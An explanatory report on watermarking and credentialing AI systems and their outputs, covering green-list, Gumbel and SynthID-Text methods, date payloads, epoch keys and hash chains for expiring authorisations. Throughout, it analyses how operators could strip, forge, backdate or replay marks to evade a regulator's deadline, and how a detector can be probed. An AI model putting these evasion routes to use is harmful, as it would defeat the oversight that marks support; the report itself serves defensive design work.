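# Watermarks and credentials that expire: marking AI systems and their outputs, and whether the marks can be stripped or forged

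## What would an expiring mark on an AI system claim?

A mark on an AI system is a machine-readable sign attached to the system or embedded in its output. The two main kinds are watermarks and credentials. A watermark is a hidden signal inside a text, an image or the model itself, and a procedure called a detector is needed to find it. A credential is a digitally signed statement that accompanies a file or a system. Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, and the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output since 2 August 2026 (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*).

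These marks help people find out whether a machine made something. A regulator might instead want them as evidence that a system still has an authorisation, which is a named issuer's permission for it to run for a stated period and purpose. A mark used this way should stop serving as evidence on the day the period ends.

Suppose a regulator authorises a company to run a language model from 1 January to 30 June 2027. The company keeps running the same model in July, and the model's answers on 1 July look just like its answers on 30 June. Someone who has one of the July answers, or who can send questions to the system, wants to know whether the authorisation is still in force.

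### Origin, time, identity and authorisation

A mark can support four different claims, which are easily confused. Origin is the claim that a particular system produced the content. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, makes only this claim for its text watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a check with the company's key estimates how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. The check cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it cannot detect text from other companies' models, which have other keys. In the July case, a claim of origin is true both before and after the deadline, so it does not help the verifier.

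A claim about time concerns the moment of generation. In *TimeMark*, Che, Du and Gao (2026) try to recover that moment from the text itself, for use in copyright disputes. A publication date doesn't establish it, since a text can go unpublished for months. A timestamp that the user adds later doesn't either, because it shows only when the user made or registered a file. The company in July could exploit the same gap by generating a text on 10 July and claiming it dates from June.

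Identity means which copy of a model, or which operator, produced the content. This matters when several companies run the same model and their authorisations end on different dates. A watermark can identify the source through a payload, which is extra information such as an account identifier. Alternatively, the provider can give each customer a separate key. The key that detects the watermark then identifies the customer without a payload. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can distinguish a service with one shared key from one with a key per customer. Anthropic states that its watermark identifies no person or organisation, but outsiders cannot currently verify this.

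Unlike origin, time and identity, which are fixed once the text exists, authorisation depends on a decision that the issuer can later change. A verifier can still infer whether a system was authorised from the other claims and a public register of permissions. If an operator's copy of the model generated the text on 10 July, and the register shows that the operator's permission ended on 30 June, then the operator ran the model without authorisation. The identity, time and register must all be reliable, and an operator who can falsify any one of them can defeat the inference.

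The word "authorised" has other meanings in the watermarking literature. In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026), the authorised party is someone with a key that lets them test certain outputs for a watermark. In *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (Li, Nian and colleagues, 2026), a publisher authorises a version of an image by approving it for release. Neither sense concerns permission to run an AI system. The published literature up to late 2026 contains no established scheme that writes the expiry of such a permission into an output watermark. *TimeMark* comes closest, but it recovers the time of generation.

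### Timestamp, expiry and revocation

A timestamp records when something happened or existed. In the classical method, which Che and colleagues trace to work by Haber and Stornetta in 1991, a trusted authority signs a short digest of a document together with the time. The signature proves that the document existed by then, and that fact does not expire.

An expiry is a time, fixed in advance, after which a mark no longer supports its claim. A verifier can check it without contacting the issuer, using only the mark and a clock that the operator cannot adjust. The drawback is that the issuer must choose the date at the start. If the regulator later extends the permission to September, the marks it issued in January carry the wrong date and the operator needs new ones.

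Revocation is the withdrawal of a mark's validity before its expiry. If the regulator finds a fault in March and withdraws the permission, every mark from January still contains the date 30 June. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for publishers who correct and reissue images. If everything a verifier trusts dates from the moment of issue, the verifier has the same inputs before and after a withdrawal and must return the same answer. To detect the withdrawal, it needs a trusted input from a source that the issuer can update. That input needs at least ⌈log₂(*n* + 1)⌉ bits to distinguish between *n* possible current versions and the case where no version is current. For a single authorisation, *n* is 1 and one bit is enough, so the main difficulty is getting an up-to-date bit to the verifier. An expiry date works despite this result because the verifier's clock supplies an input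 that changes after issue.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 480 image histories, each with four releases. With a live reference that the publisher could update, their system classified issued images as current or superseded with 99.67 per cent accuracy. They say existing watermarking work mostly covers a single round of embedding a mark, editing the content and checking for the mark, and so leaves out time and authorisation.

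A verifier can easily mistake an expired mark for a false one. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) describes an image from a pilot programme of the Arizona Secretary of State whose signed credential passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file. The paper attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. A verifier could make the same mistake in the July case. A text that the company generated in May came from an authorised system, and it remains legitimate after 1 July. For a text, a verifier should ask whether the permission was valid when the text was generated. For a running system, the verifier should ask whether the permission is valid now.

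### The parties

The issuer grants the authorisation and signs or keys the mark. The issuer may be a regulator, as in the example, or a developer that licenses its model to customers. The operator runs the system. The verifier checks the mark and could be an inspector, a court, an online platform or a customer. The adversary is anyone who wants the verifier to reach a false conclusion.

Watermark research often treats the user as the adversary and trusts the operator. In the typical arrangement that *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes, the trusted operator is the model's provider, which embeds the model's name in the program code that the model writes. A user may then rename variables or restructure the code. An employer or a court sends the code to a detection service, which tries every registered provider's key, taking about 40 milliseconds per key.

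In the July case the operator is the adversary, and it is much better placed than a user to defeat the watermark because it controls the machine and the software that applies the watermark, and may hold the key. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) distinguishes an outsider who manipulates images without knowing the producer's key from a producer who leaves the watermark out. Che and colleagues add that a provider that writes the time into its own watermark can backdate content, since nothing outside the provider prevents it. Evidence that a watermark withstands users is therefore little evidence that it would hold an operator to a deadline.

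### Four tools from cryptography

A secret key is a long random number that only chosen parties know. Most watermark detectors need the same key that was used to embed the watermark, so a party that can check for the watermark can usually also forge it.

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same string. Ko and Kim, for instance, hash an image's prompt, model identifier, random seed and size, then hash the result again with the producer's secret key. Changing any of these inputs changes the final value.

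A pseudorandom function takes a key and an input and returns a value that anyone with the key can recompute but that looks random to everyone else. In a text watermark, the input is typically the last few words, and the value determines which of several acceptable next words the model picks. Huang and colleagues use a constrained version, whose owner can issue keys that work only on some inputs.

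To make a digital signature, the owner of a private key uses it to sign a statement, and anybody can then check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one character of the statement after it is signed, the check fails. The regulator in the example could sign a statement that contains the hash of the model's file, the operator's name and the dates 1 January and 30 June 2027.

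Such a signature would prove that the regulator made the statement and that nobody has altered it. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that validated provenance does not prove that content is true and that trust in it depends on trust in the signer. A verifier would also need some reason to think that the machine it is communicating with is running the model with that hash.

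### Where a mark can sit

A mark can be placed in the output, in the model's weights or in a credential that accompanies the running system. *SoK* (2024), a survey of the field, also distinguishes watermarking models from watermarking content. The advantage of a mark in the output is that it reaches people who have no access to the system. But text generated in July carries the same watermark as text generated in June unless someone changes the key or the payload.

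A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a watermark in them can help show that one model is a copy of another. The weights do not change when a permission expires, so a watermark in them is evidence of the model's origin or identity, and another record has to give the expiry date.

A credential kept separate from the system can contain any dates the issuer chooses, and the issuer can replace it without changing the model. But because it is separate, the operator can copy it or show it while running a different system. Some proposals put the permission in the hardware instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a design in which a licence unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

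### Stripping, forgery, replay, and the missing mark

Stripping a mark means removing or weakening it so that a detector no longer finds it. A user might do this by rewriting a text. An operator can do it more easily by switching the watermark off, and the verifier cannot tell which happened.

Forgery, which the watermark literature calls spoofing, means producing a mark that passes the check even though the issuer's process did not make it. Replay means presenting a genuine old mark as if it were fresh. A replayer needs only a copy of the mark and does not have to break any cryptography. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a simple defence for chip licences, in which each licence file contains an identification number and the chip stores the largest number it has used and accepts only a licence with a larger one. A verifier that lacks such a memory or a trustworthy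 clock is exposed to replay. In July the company could answer an inspector with texts it had stored in June, or set back the clock that the check relies on.

How useful each attack is depends on what verifiers conclude when they find no mark. For AI output today, they can conclude very little. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that content with no detected mark may still be AI-generated, and it lists ordinary reasons a mark may be missing: the passage is too short, someone has translated it, or a screenshot has dropped the file's metadata. The company therefore only needs to strip the watermark from its July texts, which then look like any other unmarked text. An expiry date in the watermark would give the company more reason to remove it, since an expired mark is evidence against the company.

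Under the opposite rule, a system without a valid mark counts as unauthorised, so the company gains nothing by stripping the mark. It needs a mark that passes in July, so the threats become forgery and replay. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that need a new licence once they have used up their computing budget, and it identifies licence forgery as a key enforcement risk.

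However, the strict rule can hurt honest operators, because a missing mark counts against them even if it was lost by accident or stripped by a rival. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks that make authentic media appear synthetic and synthetic media appear authentic, and they worry that the public may disbelieve genuine recordings merely because they lack a provenance record.

Nobody could apply the strict rule to text at large either, because text written by people has no mark. The rule needs a checkpoint where a system can be blocked, such as a chip that stops without a licence or a customer's software that accepts connections only with a valid credential. A document found on the web in July 2027 has not passed through such a checkpoint, so a missing mark is not evidence that its author broke any rule.

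## How is a watermark put into AI output and read back?

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary contains 50,000 or more. At each step the model gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from Anthropic, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to follow "The weather today was cold and", while "sugary" is not. Readers seldom care which of the two likely words appears.

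To watermark text, the software uses a secret key in the random draws that select each word. Anyone who has the key can later test whether the words in a text agree with it more often than expected by chance. This method doesn't require retraining the model, and the test works without access to it.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a method that takes four steps for each token:

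1. A pseudorandom function takes the secret key and the last few tokens and returns a seed for a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and then applies softmax.
4. It draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

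The split depends on the preceding tokens, so "grey" may be green after one phrase and red after another, and no single word becomes suspiciously common. Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and each starts at 50 per cent, the probability of "overcast" rises to about 88 per cent. But if the model gives a red token a probability of 99 per cent, it still picks that token about 93 per cent of the time, even when all the alternatives are green. A simpler version of the method bans red tokens, which would sometimes prevent the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

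To read the watermark, the detector recomputes the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without the key will hit the green list for about a share γ of the tokens. If *G* of the *T* tokens in a text are green, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance predicts. Suppose a text has 400 tokens, γ is 0.5 and 260 tokens are green. Chance predicts 200 green tokens with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25) = 10, so *z* = 60/10 = 6. The probability that an unmarked text would score this high (the p-value) is about 1 in a billion.

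Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use a threshold of *z* = 4, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. They tested the method on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with passages of about 200 tokens. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the detector found 98.4 per cent of the watermarked passages and wrongly flagged none of about 500 human ones. Lowering δ to 1 distorts the text less, but the detector then found only 76.7 per cent.

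The error rate of 3 in 100,000 comes from statistical theory, and five hundred human passages are too few to confirm it. The theory assumes that each token is an independent trial. Repetition breaks this assumption because a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time, so a human text that keeps repeating a green phrase could trigger the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

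### Changing only the source of randomness

The green list makes some words more likely than they would be without the watermark. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, proposed a way to avoid this. His *Theory and AI Alignment* describes the method as replacing some of the randomness in sampling with the output of a pseudorandom function.

The key and the preceding tokens determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks the token with the largest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6 and *r* = 0.5, while "grey" has probability 0.4 and *r* = 0.7. The values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software picks "grey". The *r* values differ after other phrases, and overall the software picks "overcast" 60 per cent of the time, as ordinary sampling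 would.

The reason is that −ln(*r*)/*p* behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate *p*. Picking the largest *r*^(1/*p*) amounts to picking the event that happens first, and each event comes first with probability *p*, its share of the total rate. The method is usually called Gumbel sampling, after a probability distribution that appears in an equivalent version of the calculation.

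The detector recomputes *r* for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − *r*). Unmarked text averages 1 per token. Watermarked text scores higher because the winning tokens tend to have large values of *r*. The average is 1.5 for tokens the model gave a probability of one half and about 2.1 for those it gave one quarter. When the model is certain of a token, the average is 1, the same as in unmarked text.

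SynthID-Text, the method that Google uses for Gemini, also keeps the model's probabilities intact on average. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, call its central step tournament sampling. A hash of the key and the last four tokens provides a seed, and the seed gives each token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. For three rounds, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, and the same word may appear several times. Suppose the scores are these:

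| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The eight draws are paired as overcast–grey, overcast–overcast, windy–grey and overcast–windy. In round 1, "grey" wins the first match and "overcast" wins the second against itself. "Windy" and "grey" tie in the third, and "windy" wins the coin toss. "Windy" also wins the fourth match. In round 2, "overcast" beats "grey", and "windy" advances because it is paired with itself. In the final, "overcast" beats "windy" by 1 to 0 and becomes the next word. Its three scores average 0.67. The detector averages such scores over the whole text and compares the result with a threshold. Unmarked text averages about 0.5.

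A round multiplies each token's probability by 1 + *g* − *ḡ*, where *g* is the token's score and *ḡ* is the average score over the vocabulary, weighted by probability. Over many seeds, *g* and *ḡ* both average one half, so the factor averages 1 and no token becomes more likely on average. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which would take about a billion candidates per token, but a program can use the formula to rescale the probabilities 30 times instead.

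Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked with SynthID-Text and some not. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. On a smaller open model, the watermark slowed generation by 0.57 per cent. At equal text length, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Gumbel sampling, especially where the model had few plausible choices.

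These methods leave the probabilities unchanged only on average over keys and contexts, and a provider may use one key for a long time. Dathathri and colleagues found that both methods make a model's responses to the same prompt more alike. Repeated queries can also expose the watermark to someone without the key. *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, from ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, describes a test designed for green-list watermarks that consistently detected SynthID-Text on a local model. An inspector who could send a system thousands of similar prompts might therefore notice that its operator had switched the watermark off, but the test would not show when a particular text was written.

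### Short, factual and code passages

The evidence for a watermark grows with the square root of the text's length. If 65 per cent of tokens are green, as in the example above, *z* equals 0.3√*T*. A 100-token passage then scores 3, and it takes about 180 tokens to reach the threshold of 4. If only 55 per cent are green, it takes 1,600 tokens.

How green a text is depends largely on how much choice the model had. Researchers measure this as entropy, which is high when many tokens are plausible and low when one dominates. In Anthropic's example, a sentence names Isaac Newton's most famous work as "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice. Code often requires an exact word or symbol too, although comments and arbitrary names leave some room. In the tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the undetectable passages were typically ones the model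 had memorised. When it reproduced a sports report almost word for word, the score was −1.13, slightly below the average for unmarked text.

If Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's essay, the watermark can appear only in the corrections, which may be too few to detect. A translation carries much more of the watermark signal because Claude chooses every word.

Watermarks may carry less signal per token in text from newer models than in text from older ones. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and training on human feedback can reduce variety further. The 98.4 per cent detection rate on OPT-1.3B may therefore overstate what the same settings would achieve on a current model.

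### Payloads of several bits

The detectors described so far show only whether a watermark is present. To make the watermark carry a number, a provider could keep a separate key for each possible number and have the detector try them all. A 16-bit number would need 65,536 keys. Each extra key adds another chance of a false match. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who suggest rotating several keys for secrecy, say the detector must therefore correct for the number of tests.

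Another approach assigns each token to one bit of the payload. The pseudorandom function uses the key and the preceding tokens to choose the bit and to split the vocabulary in half. The software favours the first half if the chosen bit is 1 and the second half if it is 0. The detector repeats the assignment, groups the tokens by bit and takes a majority vote within each group.

Accuracy falls as the payload grows because fewer tokens carry each bit. The table shows calculated figures for a 400-token text in which 65 per cent of tokens fall in the favoured half, as in the earlier example, with the tokens divided equally among the bits.

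| Payload | Tokens per bit | Chance of misreading one bit | Chance of reading the whole payload correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 50 | 1.4% | 89% |
| 16 bits | 25 | 6% | 37% |
| 32 bits | 12 or 13 | 14% | 1% |

Sixteen bits are enough to give each day its own number for more than a century, but in this example the detector would misread at least one bit in most texts. A longer text reduces these errors. An error-correcting code also helps by adding redundant bits that let the detector repair a few mistakes, although those bits need tokens to carry them too. A verifier may therefore be confident that a text has a watermark but still be unable to read its payload.

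### Images

Image watermarks generally work in one of two ways. In the first, a developer trains two neural networks together, an encoder that makes faint changes to the pixels and a decoder that recovers a string of bits from them. During training, the developer crops, compresses and blurs the marked images before the decoder reads them, so that the encoder learns to make changes that survive these edits. The second is suited to diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The provider puts a secret pattern in the starting noise, and the detector runs the process in reverse to estimate that noise and look for the pattern. Since May 2026, OpenAI has put Google's image version of SynthID in its own images, alongside signed credentials. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the watermark can survive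 a screenshot, which discards the credential, while the credential can provide more information. Anyone can check an image with OpenAI's public tool.

### What providers use for text

Anthropic announced its text watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, in August 2026. Claude models released since 2 August launched with it, and by late 2026 Anthropic had added it to older models as far back as Opus 3. The watermark applies to text from Anthropic's own apps and programming interface and, for nearly all of these models, to text from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. EU rules prompted the change, but Anthropic marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

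Output from six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature, top-p or top-k setting. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens, and the other two exclude unlikely ones. According to Dathathri and colleagues, SynthID-Text works with any such settings that leave some randomness, so the limitation probably comes from how Anthropic runs these models. A developer who uses one of the six may therefore be able to weaken the watermark without editing the text.

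Anthropic's detector is in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can some companies that have to check their own Claude output. A detection does not show whether anyone has changed the text since Claude processed it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that a text may trigger the detector even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Given how the watermark works, a long translation is much more likely to trigger the detector than a few corrected commas.

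OpenAI took longer to adopt text watermarks. It decided against one for ChatGPT in 2024, after almost 30 per cent of the users it surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*. On 5 October 2026 it announced textGrain, a watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex that would reach EU users over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can turn it on for some models, where it is off by default. Like the methods above, textGrain uses a secret key to influence the choice of words, and the detector needs only the text and the key, as Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU* explains.

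In OpenAI's own tests on subjects such as psychology, the detector found about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages and about 95 per cent of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics. OpenAI measured these rates at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, which is far less strict than the threshold of *z* = 4. A platform that checked a million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 10,000 at OpenAI's rate and about 30 at the stricter threshold. OpenAI says it has not opened the detector to the public because of the risk of false positives and missed watermarks, but researchers and expert organisations can request access.

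Google says that text from the Gemini app and website carries its SynthID watermark. Its public checker accepts images, video and audio but not text, according to an October 2026 review of providers' pages by the agency Opace. Meta and Microsoft have signed the same voluntary EU code on marking as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* Signing the code is a commitment and does not show that a company already watermarks its text.

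Google has released the code for SynthID-Text, so other developers can add it to their own models. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains that models with the same tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, can share one watermark and one detector. If several operators did this, a verifier who detected the watermark could not tell from it whose system had written the text.

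## How can a watermark carry a date or an expiry?

A watermark could help the verifier in the July case in three ways. The software could write a date into the watermark's payload. It could switch to a new key (an epoch key) at regular intervals, so the key that fits a text shows when the software marked it. Or the payload could contain a fixed permission number, with the expiry date kept in a public register. Researchers have tested payloads long enough to hold a date, and one group has built a scheme with changing keys. They did this to trace texts and settle copyright disputes, so using any of the three methods to enforce an AI system's permission is an extrapolation.

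### A date in the payload

Thirty years contain 10,957 days, so a watermark needs 14 bits, which allow 16,384 values, to give each day its own number. *SAEMark* (2025) describes a 2023 method called CTWL that was meant to carry the generation time, the model version and a user ID. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) also lists a timestamp among the things a payload can hold.

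Reading 14 bits from a short text used to be unreliable, but it has become much easier. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) put 16-bit messages into 200-token texts and recovered the whole message 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with between 60.5 and 83.5 per cent for three earlier methods. It still recovered 86.0 per cent of the messages after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms.

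Those figures count a message as recovered only if every bit is right. Some papers instead report the share of individual bits that are right, which gives a higher figure. In *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), the decoder gets just over 90 per cent of the bits right for a 32-bit payload in 500 tokens. At exactly 90 per cent, with independent errors, all 32 bits would be right in only about 3 per cent of texts. One wrong bit can shift a date by as little as one day or as much as 8,192 days, which is more than 22 years. Two thirds of all 14-bit values are valid dates, so a misread date usually still looks valid. A 16-bit payload leaves two bits for a check, which would catch some of these errors.

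The payload could hold the generation date or the expiry date, which are useful in different situations. Suppose every text from the company's model contains the expiry date 30 June 2027. An inspector who prompts the system on 10 July and reads that date knows that the permission has lapsed. But someone who finds a text on the web learns only when the permission ended, not whether the text was generated before or after that date. The generation date is more useful to that person. Carrying both dates takes 28 bits, which is feasible, since Park and colleagues recovered 32-bit messages from 200-token texts 89.8 per cent of the time.

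A harder problem is that the operator's own software writes the date, which is why Che and colleagues reject date payloads. The company could backdate its texts, or in July it could set the expiry date forward to December, and the detector would read the false date as accurately as a true one. Che and colleagues also point out that a payload that stays the same for a whole time window gives outsiders a stable pattern to learn from samples.

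### A permission number and a register

A regulator could instead give each permission a number, have the watermark carry it, and publish the expiry dates in a register. Sixteen bits are enough for 65,536 permissions. If the regulator extends the company's permission to September, or withdraws it in March, it changes one entry in the register and the watermark stays the same.

Internet certificates offer a precedent for the look-up. *Scalable certificate validation and simplified PKI management* (Micali, 2002) describes servers that take a certificate's serial number and return a 20-byte proof of its current status. The servers need no secrets, because only the certificate's issuer can produce a valid proof. A register of AI permissions could work the same way, with copies on many ordinary servers that nobody has to trust.

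The register cannot date a text, since the number is the same in June and July. It suits an inspector who queries a live system and already knows the date. The company could also mark its texts with the number of another operator whose permission is still valid, unless the number is protected by a key that only that operator has. To verify a found text, one therefore needs something that ties the watermark to a time and that the operator cannot simply type in.

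### A key for each time window

Epoch keys are meant to let a watermark carry a date. If the operator has only today's key, it can mark a text as today's but not as last month's. TimeMark, by Che and colleagues, is the most developed version.

Marking a text takes four steps:

1. The system divides time into windows, for example of one minute, and computes each window's key by hashing the one before: *K*ₜ = *H*(*K*ₜ₋₁), where *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. A hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device that banks also use to guard keys, stores the whole sequence.
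2. For each request, the software draws a random string *R*, which had 10 bits in the test. A BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, expands *R* into a 63-bit payload. Any two valid payloads differ in at least 27 places, so a decoder can repair up to 13 wrong bits.
3. For the first 315 tokens, the software computes a seed from the current key, *R* and a hash of the text so far. The seed splits the vocabulary into halves, and the software favours one half or the other according to the payload bit assigned to that position.
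4. For the remaining tokens, of which there are at least 630, the software does the same but leaves *R* out of the seed.

The verifier does not know *R*, so it starts with the later tokens. It picks a candidate key, rebuilds the splits, takes a majority vote for each payload bit and corrects the errors with the BCH code to get a value for *R*. It then uses the key and that value to rebuild the splits for the first 315 tokens, and counts how many of those tokens fall in the favoured half. If at least 65 per cent do, the verifier accepts the key, and the key's window is the date. If not, it tries the next candidate.

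The key already determines the date, so the payload can be random. Generating a new payload for each text leaves no fixed pattern for an outsider to learn, but the verifier then has no known value to compare it with. The scheme therefore sets aside the first 315 tokens as a check.

Che and colleagues tested the scheme on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20 prompts for creative writing and reports. In each of 800 trials they generated one text with the watermark and one without. Each text had at least 945 tokens, or roughly 700 English words. The verifier tried the correct key and its four nearest neighbours. It dated all 800 marked texts correctly and gave no date to any unmarked text. The average score on the first 315 tokens was 0.77 for marked texts and 0.50 for unmarked ones.

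The paper claims "100% identification accuracy", but 800 trials cannot establish that. A method that failed once in 1,000 texts would still have about a 45 per cent chance of passing them all. The score of 0.77 is also well below the 0.92 that the paper's theory predicts when the two halves of the vocabulary are equally likely. The paper notes that a model usually puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so the halves are seldom equally likely. At 0.77, the majority vote would get about 6 per cent of the payload bits wrong, or three to four out of 63. The error-correcting code can repair 13, so the errors in stories and reports are well within its limit. The test did not cover computer code or formulaic text, which leave the model less choice and would cause more errors.

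TimeMark was tested only on unedited text, which the paper lists as a limitation. The seed for each token depends on a hash of everything before it, so if a user replaces the third word, every later seed changes and the rest of the watermark becomes unreadable. SynthID-Text uses only the last four tokens, so an edit disrupts the watermark only for the next few words. TimeMark would also fail on a paragraph copied from the middle of an answer. It could still be useful to a court that has the original output, but not to a regulator who collects texts from the web, because the company would only need to change one early word before publishing.

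### The price of trying many keys

Five candidate keys are enough if the verifier knows the date to within a few minutes. A verifier who knows only the year has to try every key for that year, and each wrong key adds another chance of a false match. If each wrong key passes with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* wrong keys passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is at most *np*.

Che and colleagues calculate *p* for TimeMark as 4.76 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 21 million, which is the chance of getting 205 or more heads in 315 fair coin tosses. A year has 525,600 one-minute windows, so searching all of them gives an unmarked text at most about a 2.5 per cent chance of a false date. With daily windows, this falls to about 0.002 per cent. The table compares TimeMark's threshold with two looser ones: the 1 per cent false positive rate that OpenAI used in its tests and the *z* = 4 threshold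 from the green-list method.

| False positive rate per key | Chance of a false date, 365 daily keys | Chance of a false date, 525,600 one-minute keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | almost certain |
| about 0.003% (*z* = 4) | 1% | almost certain |
| 4.76 × 10⁻⁸ (TimeMark) | 0.002% | 2.5% |

A detector that can reliably tell whether a text has a watermark may thus be useless for telling when the text was generated. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves that the bound on false positives rises with the number of keys. It proposes reserving some tokens for testing only whether a watermark is present, which makes the bound independent of the number of keys. *MarkTune* (2025) gives some experimental support for the idea that false positives add up across keys. When ten wrong keys were tried on text marked with another key, each triggered at about the intended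 rate of 1 per cent, so each added its own 1 per cent but no more.

TimeMark's real error rate should be lower than 2.5 per cent, because the calculation behind that figure ignores error correction. A wrong key produces an effectively random 63-bit string, and fewer than 1 per cent of such strings are within 13 errors of a valid payload. If the decoder rejects all the others, the chance of a false date across every minute of a year drops below 0.03 per cent. The published procedure does not explicitly include this rejection, but it would be easy to add.

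There is also reason to expect a rate higher than 1 in 21 million, because that figure treats each token as an independent coin toss. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found in large-scale experiments that the thresholds of earlier text watermarks let through far more false positives than theory predicted when the intended rate was very low. The TimeMark trials were too small to test the 1 in 21 million figure. They produced no false matches in about 7,200 checks with a wrong key, which rules out only error rates above roughly 1 in 2,400.

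Searching also takes computing time. If each key took 40 milliseconds, as in the service that detects watermarks in program code, searching a year of daily keys would take 15 seconds and a year of one-minute keys almost six hours. There is little reason to use one-minute keys for an expiry date. The verifier in the July case has to know whether the text dates from before or after midnight on 30 June, and daily keys work as well for that as one-minute keys. Even a single key for the whole permission period would be enough to distinguish text from that period from later text.

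Frequent key changes also affect how easily people can attack the watermark. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) found that using more keys makes a watermark harder to learn and forge but easier to remove. With three keys, its removal attack succeeded 36.2 per cent of the time and its forgery attack 13.0 per cent. The result may apply less strongly to epoch keys, since only one is in use at any moment, but an attacker can collect answers over several days.

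### Which way the chain runs

TimeMark makes each key by hashing the previous one. Nobody can reverse the hash function, so a provider that has today's key cannot compute yesterday's, and it cannot backdate a text unless it kept the old key. But anyone who has one key can compute the later ones. If the key changes daily, someone who extracts the key for 29 June from the hardware can hash it twice to get the key for 1 July, and can continue until the chain ends.

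This is the wrong direction for an expiry. The regulator wants to stop supplying keys on 30 June, so that a text with a July key shows the operator still had permission in July. If one key leaks at any time during the six months, the operator can make its own July keys and the regulator's decision to stop has no effect.

A chain that runs the other way avoids this. *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (Lamport, 1981) uses one for logging in to a computer over a line that others can tap. The user picks a secret *x*, hashes it 1,000 times and gives the computer the final result. The first password is *x* hashed 999 times, the next is *x* hashed 998 times, and so on. The computer checks each password by hashing it once and comparing the result with the last value it accepted. An eavesdropper who has recorded every password so far still cannot work out the next, because that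 would require inverting the hash.

*Timed Efficient Stream Loss-Tolerant Authentication (TESLA)* (Perrig, Song and colleagues, 2005) describes a protocol that uses the values in such a chain as keys, one per time interval. It is designed for broadcasting data to many receivers who do not trust one another. The sender picks the last key at random and computes the earlier ones from it, so that *K*ₜ₋₁ = *H*(*K*ₜ), then publishes each key a short time after using it. A receiver that misses some keys can recompute them from any later one.

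Micali applied the same construction to expiry. His scheme, NOVOMODO, published in the *1st Annual PKI Research Workshop—Proceedings*, puts the end of a 365-link chain into a certificate. Each day the certificate remains valid, the issuer releases the next link back. Anyone can check a link by hashing it once for each day since issue. If the issuer revokes the certificate, it withholds the remaining links, and nobody else can compute them.

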